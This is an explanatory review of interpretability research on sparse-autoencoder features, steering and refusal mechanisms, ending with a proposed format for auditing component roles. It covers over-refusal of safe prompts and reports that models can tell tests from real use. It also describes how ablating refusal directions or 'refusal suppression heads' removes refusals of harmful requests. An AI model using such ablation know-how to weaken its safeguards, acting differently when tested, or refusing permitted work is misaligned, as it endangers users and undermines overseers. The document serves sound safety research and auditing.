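In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features in Llama 3.1 8B, including one in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". The feature responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they turned it up, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they turned it down, coffee disappeared from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

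A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model avoided the word "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral and used words like "casket" instead. Two features in other layers have the same label, but they respond to different words and steer the model differently. Another feature is active on 96.67% of tokens, although its label mentions climate change.

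None of these results is a reversal. The "coff" feature promotes words containing "coff", which is consistent with when it fires. But its label is wrong, so an engineer who trusted the label would be surprised by how the feature behaves. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and don't estimate how common such features are.

Their "suppression" is also much stronger than removal. They multiply a feature's activation by one plus a coefficient, so a coefficient of −1 would remove it. The coffin experiment used −20, which multiplies the activation by −19. A standard SAE never produces negative activations, so results like this show the effect of giving the model the opposite of a feature, not what the feature normally contributes.

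### Why activity can't reveal the sign

Even a perfect description of when a feature fires would not show whether its effect is positive or negative. Guo and colleagues prove this for a broad class of methods that rank features by how their activity varies with the output over ordinary text. They call these rankings discovery scores.

A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose two numbers inside a model, *a* and *b*, are always equal on ordinary text, and the output always equals them too. The model could be computing the output as *a*, *b* or 2*b* − *a*, and an experimenter could not tell which from any amount of ordinary text. But if the experimenter raises *a* alone by 1, the output rises by 1 in the first case, stays the same in the second and falls by 1 in the third.

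In the "Turkish" example from the start of this reference, the feature that made the right answer less likely ranked only 23rd in discovery. Removing the top-ranked feature changed the residual stream four times as much as removing that feature did, but barely affected the answer.

Gradients were much better at choosing features. Guo and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and task to see which method ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first. The gradient estimate did so in 16 combinations, the discovery score in three, and the size of a simple linear predictor's coefficient in one.

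Their analysis also shows how multiplying a feature's average activation by its average effect per unit can give an estimate with the wrong sign. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on each of three prompts, and each unit of activation raises the output by 1. On a fourth prompt its activation is 4, and each unit lowers the output by 1. The average activation is 1.75 and the average effect per unit is +0.5, so the estimated effect is about +0.9, and the feature looks helpful. The true average effect is (1 + 1 + 1 − 4) / 4 = −0.25.

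The two figures differ because the feature's activation and the model's sensitivity to it vary together. Guo and colleagues found that this difference was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the features they removed. Someone who multiplies a typical activation by a typical sensitivity could easily call such a feature helpful even though removing it would improve the output.

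### Turning a feature up and down

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature once, at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that one test isn't enough. Their steering grid varies the strength and compares a single feature with a set of features and with random directions.

One of their features in Qwen3-1.7B has the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it is most active when the model says things like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions about its identity and added different amounts of the feature's direction:

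| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Increasing or decreasing the feature's activation reduces disclaimers. At +500, the model often produces text about being deep in contemplation instead. The label describes the text that activates the feature, but strengthening the feature doesn't necessarily produce more of that text.

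The reversal here depends on the dose, not the input. Adding some of the direction to a model at a dose of −500 would increase disclaimers, while adding the same amount at 0 would reduce them. In principle, some prompts could start on the rising side of the curve and others on the falling side, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen didn't test that for individual prompts.

The pushes are also very large. Adding 500 changes the residual stream by roughly a third of its average length in this layer, which is about 1,577. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had varied wording and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so some of the drop in disclaimers may be the model starting to break down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had also set a test for a switch in advance, and this case didn't pass it.

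They consider a feature in Gemma-2-2B a cleaner example. Pushing it in the negative direction reduced disclaimers from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%, and the model began to speak as "we" in every answer. The text stayed about as varied as normal. However, the label implies that a negative push should reduce disclaimers, so the effect had the expected sign. The switch to "we" was a side effect that nobody would have guessed from the label.

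Switches like these seem to be uncommon, or at least hard to find. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch. They point out that the model's text had usually become incoherent before steering was strong enough for a switch to appear, so the screen is weak evidence of how many exist. Guo and colleagues ran into a similar limit. Their gradient estimates nearly always had the right sign when they steered with a feature's maximum normal activation, but at five times that strength most were off by more than half.

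Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features, related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, separately and together. Pushing any one of them to −500 left recipes and car instructions intact. Pushing all three to −500 at once produced placeholders in 7 of 72 answers. One tomato soup recipe, for example, gave its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". Random directions that distorted the residual stream by a similar amount produced placeholders in 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other sets of three features produced none in 360.

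So the effect of one feature can depend heavily on whether others are available. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Ma and colleagues that the effects of the strongest features mostly add up. They removed features, whereas these experiments subtracted large fixed amounts at every token, whether or not the features were active there.

### Persona features

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found features whose negative direction also has a recognisable meaning. They compared Gemma-3-4B acting as a normal assistant, playing one of four characters (such as an English teacher or a dog) and writing stories. Ninety-two of the features they identified make text more vivid and literary. Steering in the negative direction with 11 of these brought back the assistant persona, as well as making the text plainer. The assistant either commented on the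 role it was supposed to play or made the character speak like an assistant.

Danilov and colleagues measured this along the direction in the residual stream from the normal assistant to the characters. Positive steering with each of the 11 features moved the model towards the characters, and negative steering moved it towards the assistant. At the vast majority of later layers, the shift was much larger than with random features.

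Each of these features has one consistent effect, with a name for each end of its range, so they aren't examples of reversal. Nine of the 11 are also almost inactive when the model is answering as the assistant, so removing them there would have almost no effect. Only pushing their activations below zero makes the model act more like the assistant.

One of them, feature 133 in layer 9, may be an example of value reversal, though. It makes the model speak from inside a character. It was active in nearly all replies by three of the four characters, but in only 4.3% of normal assistant replies. That share rose to 23% for one group of messages in which users expressed stress, and the assistant sometimes answered with stage directions and theatrical language. Negative steering moved the sample replies back towards normal. Users want immersion in a roleplay, but a stressed person probably does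 not want it from an assistant. The feature seems to do the same thing in both cases, although for the assistant Danilov and colleagues give only a handful of examples and no success rate.

### Features with steadier effects

Much of this trouble comes from choosing features by what activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAE features are good for steering if researchers select the right ones. Hoang and colleagues summarise that work as distinguishing input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. A feature is rarely both, according to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, so choosing features by their activation will mostly turn up ones that steer poorly.

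This is a good reason not to dismiss SAE features as a tool. It doesn't settle whether their roles reverse, because a feature with a strong average effect on the output can still have the opposite effect on a minority of prompts.

The best evidence that a feature's effect keeps the same sign across contexts comes from the simplest features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to one word or its close variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the logit of its word. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, this lowered the logit significantly more than removing similarly active features did. They also report that, in Llama-3.1-8B, removal lowered the logit for 88.3% of 2,872 such features, which means those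 features had supported their own word.

These are averages over all the places where a feature was active. Most of the features support their word overall, but each may not do so in some places. The other 11.7% had an average effect of zero or in the opposite direction, even in this easy case.

A feature can also have a steady effect on this measure without being helpful. Each feature fires when its word has just appeared, and Cho and colleagues measured the score for the same word coming next. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so a feature that always raises this score would usually be promoting a wrong answer.

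The effects were larger in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the network lowered its word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter, depending on the SAE. This fits the idea that a feature near the output has fewer layers after it to weaken or redirect its contribution.

A feature's effect also depends on which SAE it comes from. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of features from two SAEs for the same Gemma model, with both features in each pair standing for the same word. Features from one SAE had reliably larger effects on later layers than their counterparts from the other. They also report that words nearly always kept roughly their original rank when they removed features using the LlamaScope SAEs, and less often with most of the other SAEs. But they used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a related DeepSeek model, so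 the models could explain this difference instead of the SAEs.

### Whether features reverse less often than heads

In theory, features should have steadier effects than attention heads, which can write a different vector on every prompt. This is clearest in the last layer, where a feature's effect on a given logit difference, measured by zero ablation, can't change sign between prompts.

The experiments don't yet show that features are steadier earlier in the network. Hoang and colleagues found 14 flips among 10,871 features, while Li and colleagues found two reversals among four heads in Gemma-2b. These counts don't show that heads are far less steady than features, because Li and colleagues tested heads with unusually large effects and measured the probability of one answer, whereas Hoang and colleagues looked for flips of the entire output. A head that copies names raises a different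 name on each prompt, so it would probably appear as a diffuse cloud in Hoang and colleagues' analysis and not count as a flip.

A fair comparison would remove heads and features from the same model on the same prompts, and record the sign of each effect on the same logit difference. None of these studies did that, so for now the safest expectation is that late-layer features with a narrow meaning, such as a single word, will rarely reverse, while middle-layer features need testing on each kind of input, as heads do.

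## What the evidence does to claims about refusal

An engineer who reads that "this feature implements refusal" may want to amplify the feature to make a model safer. But the label combines at least five claims:

1. The feature is active when the model refuses.
2. Adding it causes refusal.
3. Removing it prevents refusal.
4. Nothing else in the model does the same job.
5. Its effect has the same sign on every relevant input.

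The best-known result of this kind concerns a direction in the residual stream, not an SAE feature. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). According to a summary in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), removing the direction can reduce refusal of harmful instructions, and amplifying it can make a model refuse even harmless ones. This supports the claims about adding and removing but doesn't establish the other three. The word "single" in the 2024 title makes it easy to assume that nothing else mediates refusal.

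### Features that are active during a refusal

Activity during a refusal is weak evidence that a feature causes it. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, for a Molotov cocktail manual, which it refused to write. They found 52 SAE features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then held each feature at a high value and measured how often the model refused 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests. (The percentages they report fit a sample of 113 unsafe and 137 safe prompts.)

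Without steering, the model refused 57.5% of the unsafe prompts. Of the 52 features, eight raised this rate by more than five percentage points when amplified, but 26 lowered it by more than five. Some of these changes could be due to chance, and holding a feature at a high value can damage the model. Still, amplifying one of the 52 at random would probably have made the model refuse less.

Researchers usually narrow the list of candidate features by comparing two groups of prompts. Joad and colleagues look for features that fire more often on harmful prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered. They leave out harmful prompts it answered and benign prompts it refused, because the model is already misbehaving on those. But only the excluded prompts could separate a refusal feature from a harm feature, since in the remaining groups the model refuses every harmful prompt and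 answers every benign one. A common way to find a refusal direction, subtracting average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones, has the same problem.

Models seem to represent harm and refusal separately. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used seven categories of harmful request to look for features behind refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They treated features that appeared in all seven categories as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest as harm features. Strongly suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing much larger random sets of features reduced it by only 5% and 19%.

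The harm features act at least partly through the refusal features. A harm feature is active when the model refuses, and suppressing it makes refusal less likely, but its role is closer to recognising danger. The sorting rule can misclassify features, since one that detects danger in general would appear in all seven categories and count as a refusal feature. The suppression also pushed the features below zero, so it doesn't show what simply removing them would do.

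Feature labels are also inconclusive. Joad and colleagues had a language model describe the features that several types of refusal share. It described some of them as related to harm when the examples came from one dataset, and as related to a model's limited abilities when the examples came from another.

### Adding it causes refusal

The evidence that some components can cause refusal is much stronger. Feature 22373, the most effective of the 52 in Phi-3 Mini, raised refusal of WildGuard's unsafe prompts from 58.3% to 96.0% when O'Brien and colleagues held it at 12. They chose 12 because values up to 10 mostly left the model's answers unchanged.

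Other features have weaker effects, even in large groups. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) amplified two sets of 250 features in Gemma-2-9B-IT, one chosen for its activity on harmful requests and the other for its activity on questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" They raised each set to its usual level on those prompts while asking the model 50 ordinary questions. The model refused 8 of the 50 with the harm set amplified and 7 with the self-reference set. Random sets caused no refusals in 150 trials (three runs of the same 50 questions).

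The comparison with random sets shows that the effect is real, but the model still answered about 85% of the questions. The result applies to each set of 250 features as a whole and doesn't show what any single feature does.

The model gave different reasons for refusing depending on which set was amplified. With the harm set, it refused to explain how to learn Spanish, calling this a "potentially dangerous endeavor". With the self-reference set, it replied that a language model can't personally learn a language.

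Joad and colleagues compared directions for eleven types of refusal, including crime, hate speech, professional advice, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as human. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. Recomputing a direction from different prompts of the same type typically gave a similarity of 0.95 or higher, so the differences between types aren't noise.

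Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the model responded to 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. In Gemma, every direction raised refusal of harmful prompts to at least 92% and of benign prompts to at least 93%. They conclude that the directions work like a single control for whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse.

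Part of this agreement comes from the high steering strength, since all the directions look alike when a model refuses almost everything. At lower strengths, the directions for requests that are incomplete or impossible to answer raised refusal to that level a little more slowly, but they followed the same trade-off between harmful and benign prompts. Directions built from SAE features differed more. In Llama, the crime direction raised refusal of benign prompts from 50% to 98%, but refusal of harmful prompts only from 50% to 59%.

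Khindkar and Povarova found more direct evidence that a direction can change the manner of a refusal. They added the direction for harmful requests while Gemma responded to ten questions about itself, which it already refused to answer. Safety words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. The refusal rate stayed above 80%, so measuring it alone would have missed most of the direction's effect.

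### Removing it prevents refusal

Removal experiments suggest that refusals of different kinds of prompts depend on different components. When Khindkar and Povarova removed the harm set, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused every question about itself. Removing the self-reference set lowered refusal of questions about the model from 100% to 35%, while refusal of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 95%. These percentages come from only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind.

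The fall to 35% also overstates the change in behaviour, because it comes from a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. A language model that judged the same experiment counted outright refusals separately from deflections, in which the tested model avoids the question more softly. By its count, outright refusals fell from 65% to 40%, while deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Only 10% of the responses were neither, so most of the time the tested model still didn't give the user what they asked for.

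Joad and colleagues report a similar split by type of request. Removing their main safety direction greatly reduced refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. They caution that some of the reduction was expected, because they built the safety tests from prompts the model had originally refused.

In the pooled results, which used a shared set of harmful prompts that Gemma had refused, removing the direction for any one category ended at most 14% of the refusals, and removing the main safety direction ended only 1.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the large reduction unless the two sets of prompts were very different. Either way, anyone claiming that removing the direction prevents refusal needs to specify which refusals.

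### Nothing else does the same job

Phi-3 Mini has at least two features that can cause refusal. Holding feature 20528 at 12 raised refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 58.3% to 79.1%, and holding both at 12 raised it to 98.8%. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's ordinary refusals don't depend on a single feature.

Some of the alternatives may be invisible in an intact model. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. These features resemble the backup heads in GPT-2, which matter for the name task only after the main heads are removed.

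The number of components that do "the same job" also depends on how broadly one defines refusal. A model may decline because a request is dangerous or because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these two kinds of refusal using 213 groups of four matched prompts. A group might include one prompt asking for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist and another asking for a real person's private number, each paired with a control that has nearly the same wording but that the model should answer.

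For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in activations between the refused prompts and their controls. At the layer where the two resulting directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction midway between them, which they read as a large shared component. That isn't separate evidence, because it follows from the first number. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of *c*, then

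projection of each onto the midway direction = √((1 + *c*) / 2)

This gives 0.92 for *c* = 0.70. Even two perpendicular vectors, with *c* = 0, would score 0.71.

Son and colleagues' classifiers are more informative. One trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, where guessing would give 50%. One trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals. The signals specific to each kind of refusal became strong only in the last few layers, and Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. Adding either refusal direction generally made the models refuse more of the controls, but the size of the increase varied a lot between model families.

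Abstention is a related behaviour, in which the model says that a question has no reliable answer. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an abstention direction from questions with missing evidence, maths problems with no solution and questions with false premises. Adding it made three models abstain on 78–100% of similar questions that they had previously answered, and on 88–93% of questions from a trivia set that played no part in building the direction. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama model replied that there was no record of any such person. (The answer is Cleopatra.)

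The abstention direction was only partly aligned with the refusal direction, and the two led to different wording. With the refusal direction, the same Llama model wrote that it couldn't provide information on the question. But pushing against the abstention direction weakened safety refusals in all three models. Removing the part that overlapped with the refusal direction reduced this side effect in two of the models but didn't eliminate it in any.

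Lim and colleagues built the abstention direction entirely from harmless questions, so an engineer would have no reason to suspect from its origin or label that it affects safety. Someone who used it to stop a model from saying "I don't know" too often could accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

### A steady push that helps and harms

Whether the effect always has the same sign depends on the output measure. O'Brien and colleagues amplified feature 22373 in Phi-3 Mini and measured the percentage of prompts the model refused. XSTest, a second benchmark, includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

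| Prompts | Right response | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard, unsafe | Refuse | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| WildGuard, safe | Answer | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| XSTest, unsafe | Refuse | 90.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| XSTest, safe | Answer | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 |

Amplifying the feature raises the refusal rate in every row. It raises the share of correct responses on unsafe prompts but lowers it on safe ones, which is a clear value reversal.

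Whether the feature helps on average therefore depends on who uses the model. Suppose a fraction *u* of prompts are unsafe, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With the feature at 12, the change in right responses on WildGuard, in percentage points, is

37.7·*u* − 62.3·(1 − *u*)

which is positive only if more than 62% of prompts are unsafe. At 10, the threshold is 52%. For feature 20528 at 12, which raised refusal of safe prompts only to 19.5%, it is 39%. Refusing a safe prompt may be a much smaller mistake than answering an unsafe one, which would lower all three thresholds. But a benchmark that contains only unsafe prompts would rank feature 22373 first and give no hint of the cost.

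O'Brien and colleagues suggest amplifying the feature only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as possibly unsafe. This is a sensible response to a value reversal, where the only uncertainty is what kind of prompt it is.

It would also limit a second kind of damage, the loss of accuracy. With the feature set to 12, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 36.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and from 82.5% to 35.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among these answers. On MMLU, the model instead became much more likely to choose option C. Amplifying an unrelated philosophy feature could do even more damage, so they blame the steering method more than anything specific to refusal.

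These experiments force a feature to be active everywhere, so they don't show what it normally contributes. On a safe prompt where the feature is inactive, removing it would do nothing. The best evidence of a value reversal from removal comes from Joad and colleagues. Their safety direction had been supporting both correct and mistaken refusals, since removing it reduced refusals of harmful prompts and brought mistaken refusals of benign prompts close to zero.

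### Whether the effect on refusal changes sign

A component's effect on refusal reverses only if the component makes refusal more likely on some prompts and less likely on others. Three results come close to showing this, but each has another plausible explanation.

The largest change comes from the philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini, one of the 52 features active when the model refused the Molotov cocktail prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified it, refusal of unsafe prompts fell from 57.5% to 34%, while refusal of safe prompts rose from 5.8% to 30%. Chance is unlikely to explain changes this large. But the two rates ended up almost equal, as we would expect if the model had mostly stopped responding to what the prompt asked. O'Brien and colleagues also say that this feature makes the model discuss philosophy even when the prompt has nothing to do with it. General damage to the model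 therefore seems a more likely explanation than the feature having a second role in refusal.

Setting one feature in Llama 3.1 8B to a value of 2 raised refusal of WildGuard's unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 73.1% but lowered refusal of XSTest's unsafe prompts from 96.0% to 92.5%. The drop on XSTest is seven prompts out of 200. The benchmarks also used different judges, so the opposite effects could come from differences in how the judges count refusals.

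The third case is Qwen-7B-Chat with the direction for incomplete requests. In the main test by Joad and colleagues, steering with this direction left the refusal rate on harmful prompts unchanged at 50%. In a separate test on 25 harmful prompts that the model had originally refused, steering removed the refusal in 60% of cases. If that share also applied to the 50 originally refused prompts in the main test, steering would have removed 30 refusals. For the total to stay at 50, the model would have had to start refusing 30 prompts it had not refused before.

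That would be a striking reversal that the unchanged average doesn't show. However, the evidence for it combines two tests that used different judges. Steering with this direction tends to produce replies about not understanding the request, which one judge might count as refusals and the other might not. Comparing replies to each prompt before and after steering, with the same judge, would show whether the effect reverses.

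Several of the other experiments couldn't have detected a change of sign. In Khindkar and Povarova's test, Gemma refused none of the 50 ordinary questions before steering, so amplifying a feature set could only add refusals. Lim and colleagues' test has the same limitation, because they measured added abstention only on questions that the model had answered. Son and colleagues kept only groups of prompts on which all six models refused and answered as intended. This selection gives clean directions, but it excludes the prompts on which a refusal component is most likely to push the model toward the wrong response.

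Value reversal in refusal is therefore well established, but effect reversal is inferred mainly from other behaviours, where steering has the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. This inference is reasonable because researchers build refusal directions in much the same way as other steering vectors.

### Scores that leave out the sign

Some methods for finding safety components discard the information that would reveal a reversal. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, score an attention head on a harmful prompt by

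score = KL(output probabilities with the head ‖ output probabilities without it)

KL divergence is never negative, so a head gets a high score if removing it changes the output a lot, whether the model then refuses less or more. Zhou and colleagues argue that a high score most likely indicates a head that supports safety, because any departure from the original refusal suggests a shift towards complying.

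Here is a made-up case where that fails, treating the output as a simple choice between refusing and answering. The intact model refuses with a probability of 80%:

| Head removed | Refusal probability afterwards | Head's effect on refusal | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | +0.20 | 0.09 |
| B | 93% | −0.13 | 0.09 |

The two heads get the same score, although A supports refusal and B opposes it.

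The assumption that a high-scoring head supports refusal is safer for a model that refuses almost every harmful prompt. If the intact model refuses with a probability of 99%, removing a head that opposes refusal might raise this to 99.9%, for a score of only 0.014. Removing a head that supports refusal might lower it to 80%, for a score of 0.18. Even then, a head that changes only the wording of a refusal can also score highly, because the score covers all possible next tokens. For whole datasets, Zhou and colleagues use the angles between the main directions of the model's activations before and after removal, and these angles are also unsigned.

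Some heads do oppose refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In several models with poor safety records, this estimate stayed high while the model thought about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

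They then calculated how much each attention head raised or lowered the estimate at those tokens. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered it strongly. Removing some of these "refusal suppression heads" brought the share of harmful responses below 10% in poorly aligned models. An unsigned score could easily rank such heads among the most important for safety, and an engineer who protected them for that reason would preserve heads that suppress refusal.

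The classifier learned from refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones, so its estimate may partly reflect the harmfulness of the request instead of refusal. The removal results don't depend on the classifier in the same way, because Yin and colleagues also judged the model's responses. These heads suppress refusal, which is consistently harmful on the harmful prompts, so those results alone don't show a reversal. GPT-2's negative name movers are similarly harmful on the name task. Suppressing refusal would be useful on a benign prompt that the model is about to refuse by mistake, and that would be a value reversal.

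More recent methods can also fail to distinguish components that support refusal from those that oppose it. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) search for all the parts of a safety circuit at once by learning which components to keep. Their general objective is to keep as few as possible while minimising the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. This favours any component the circuit needs to reproduce the output, including one that opposes refusal. They check the result by removing the whole circuit and measuring harmful responses. This test can show whether the circuit as a whole reduces harmful responses, but not whether some of its components work against the rest.

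Adding a sign to the score doesn't help if the researcher then discards it or averages over it. Suppose one head has an effect of +0.15 on the refusal probability on each of 100 prompts. Another has an effect of +0.3 on 50 of them and −0.3 on the other 50. Three ways of summarising their effects give:

| Summary | Steady head | Reversing head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average effect | 0.15 | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | 0.15 | 0.30 |
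| Average after setting negative effects to zero | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Each of the first two summaries hides either the reversing head or its sign. If we set negative effects to zero to search only for heads that support refusal, the two heads look identical.

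## How an audit can record roles that depend on the input

A role record is a table that lists a component's signed effects on each kind of input tested, in place of a single label. It keeps the signs that unsigned or clipped scores lose, and it shows which kinds of input the effects were measured on, which a label like "refusal feature" leaves out.

### What current guidance asks for

Most published guidance on auditing interpretability evidence still only calls for rules to be developed. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared rules for checking such studies but don't aim to give specific ones. Their examples of good practice include testing several sets of prompts, reporting negative cases and trying the method on a random model. These checks would catch some reversals, but a study could pass all of them and still report only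 one average effect. As a precedent, they cite a list of the minimum information biologists report about gene-activity experiments so that others can interpret and repeat them. A role record could likewise list the information others need to interpret and repeat ablations.

A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, also needs to state which inputs a component's role holds for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition that limits the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". Evidence that a feature causes refusal in one setting can't support a safety case for a different setting.

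Auditors would need access to the model's internals to make or check a role record. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include deep access to non-public information in their definition of frontier AI auditing. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that narrow mechanistic evidence about a specific claim is already feasible when laboratories cooperate. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) also argues for access, because models can increasingly tell tests from real use. If so, a component's role might also depend on whether the prompt looks like a test, so an audit should try both kinds of prompt.

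### The fields of a role record

A minimal record has six fields, filled in here for an imaginary feature:

| Field | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Component | One feature of a named SAE, in a named version of a model |
| Intervention and baseline | Feature set to zero at every token, then repeated with its average value |
| Output measure | Probability that the reply is a refusal |
| Kinds of input | Four kinds, with 300 independently collected prompts of each |
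| Signed effects | Mean, spread and share reversed for each kind |
| Other components | All intact, then repeated with a known backup removed |

The component field includes the model version because roles can change during training, as they did between Pythia checkpoints. Removing a feature, amplifying it and pushing it below zero are different interventions, so each needs its own entries.

The output measure should not depend on which answer is correct. The record can list the right response separately, so that readers can tell value reversals from effect reversals. It also helps to record more than one measure, because the same group of heads can be helpful by one and harmful by another. When Wang removed the writers and cancellers together from the smallest Pythia model on the modular task, the right answer's average lead fell by 0.14 nats, but accuracy rose from 55.6% to 64.0%.

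These choices still matter when a role carries over to new inputs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) used symbolic yes/no prompts to choose a set of attention heads. Removing these heads also lowered accuracy on a task in ordinary language more than removing random heads from the same layers did. How far the heads' role carried over depended on the ordering, the output measure and the replacement method.

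The share reversed is the fraction of prompts on which the effect's sign is the opposite of what the label implies. Auditors need to set a minimum effect size for counting a sign, especially if they estimate refusal rates from sampled replies. With 100 replies before removal and 100 after, the standard error of the effect on one prompt can be as large as 7 percentage points, so the sign of a 3-point effect is unreliable. For features whose effects on the whole output are diffuse, the record should give signs only for a specific output.

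### A worked example

Suppose an SAE feature has the label "refusal feature" because it is active during refusals and amplifying it makes a model refuse. Auditors remove it on 300 prompts of each of four kinds. The numbers below are made up, and effects are in percentage points:

| Kind of prompt | Right response | Mean effect on refusal | Standard deviation | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
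| Direct harmful requests | Refuse | +30 | 10 | 0% |
| Harmful requests framed as fiction | Refuse | −15 | 14 | 86% |
| Ordinary requests | Answer | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Answer | +25 | 15 | 5% |

The feature makes refusal more likely on direct harmful requests and less likely on fictional ones, which is an effect reversal. It also makes refusal more likely on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where refusing is a mistake, which is a value reversal. The unweighted average of the four rows is +10, which isn't close to the value in any row.

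An engineer who knows only the label would probably amplify the feature everywhere. That would likely cause more mistaken refusals, and it could make the model more willing to help with harmful requests framed as fiction.

An engineer who looks only at the average effect on right responses would do the opposite. Suppose that 90% of real requests are ordinary, 8% are harmless but sound dangerous, 1% are direct harmful requests and 1% are harmful requests framed as fiction. The feature's effect on the share of right responses is then

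0.01·30 − 0.01·15 − 0.08·25 = −1.85

Deleting the feature would therefore raise the share of correct responses by 1.85 percentage points. But it would also lower the refusal rate on direct harmful requests by 30 points. These requests are rare, so the drop has little effect on the average.

With the full record, an engineer would have good reason not to do either. The usual remedy for a value reversal, amplifying the feature only on prompts that a classifier flags as harmful, would be unsafe here because the classifier should also flag the fictional requests. After measuring the effect of amplification separately, the engineer could amplify the feature only on direct harmful requests and then investigate the fictional ones. Since this is an SAE feature, the cause of the reversal must lie in later layers. Repeating the measurements in that row with other refusal features removed might show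 which of them are involved.

### How many prompts are enough

None of the 300 direct harmful requests in the example showed a reversal, but that doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If a fraction *p* of such prompts reverse, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

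For 300 prompts with no reversals, the upper limit on the reversal rate is 0.99%. At a rate just under that, a million direct harmful requests would still produce almost 10,000 reversals. If the auditors had split the 300 prompts evenly among the four kinds of prompt, the limit for a kind with no reversals would be 3.9%.

The prompts also have to be independent. If the auditors made all 300 from ten templates, and the template determines the sign, they have only ten independent observations, and the limit rises to 26%.

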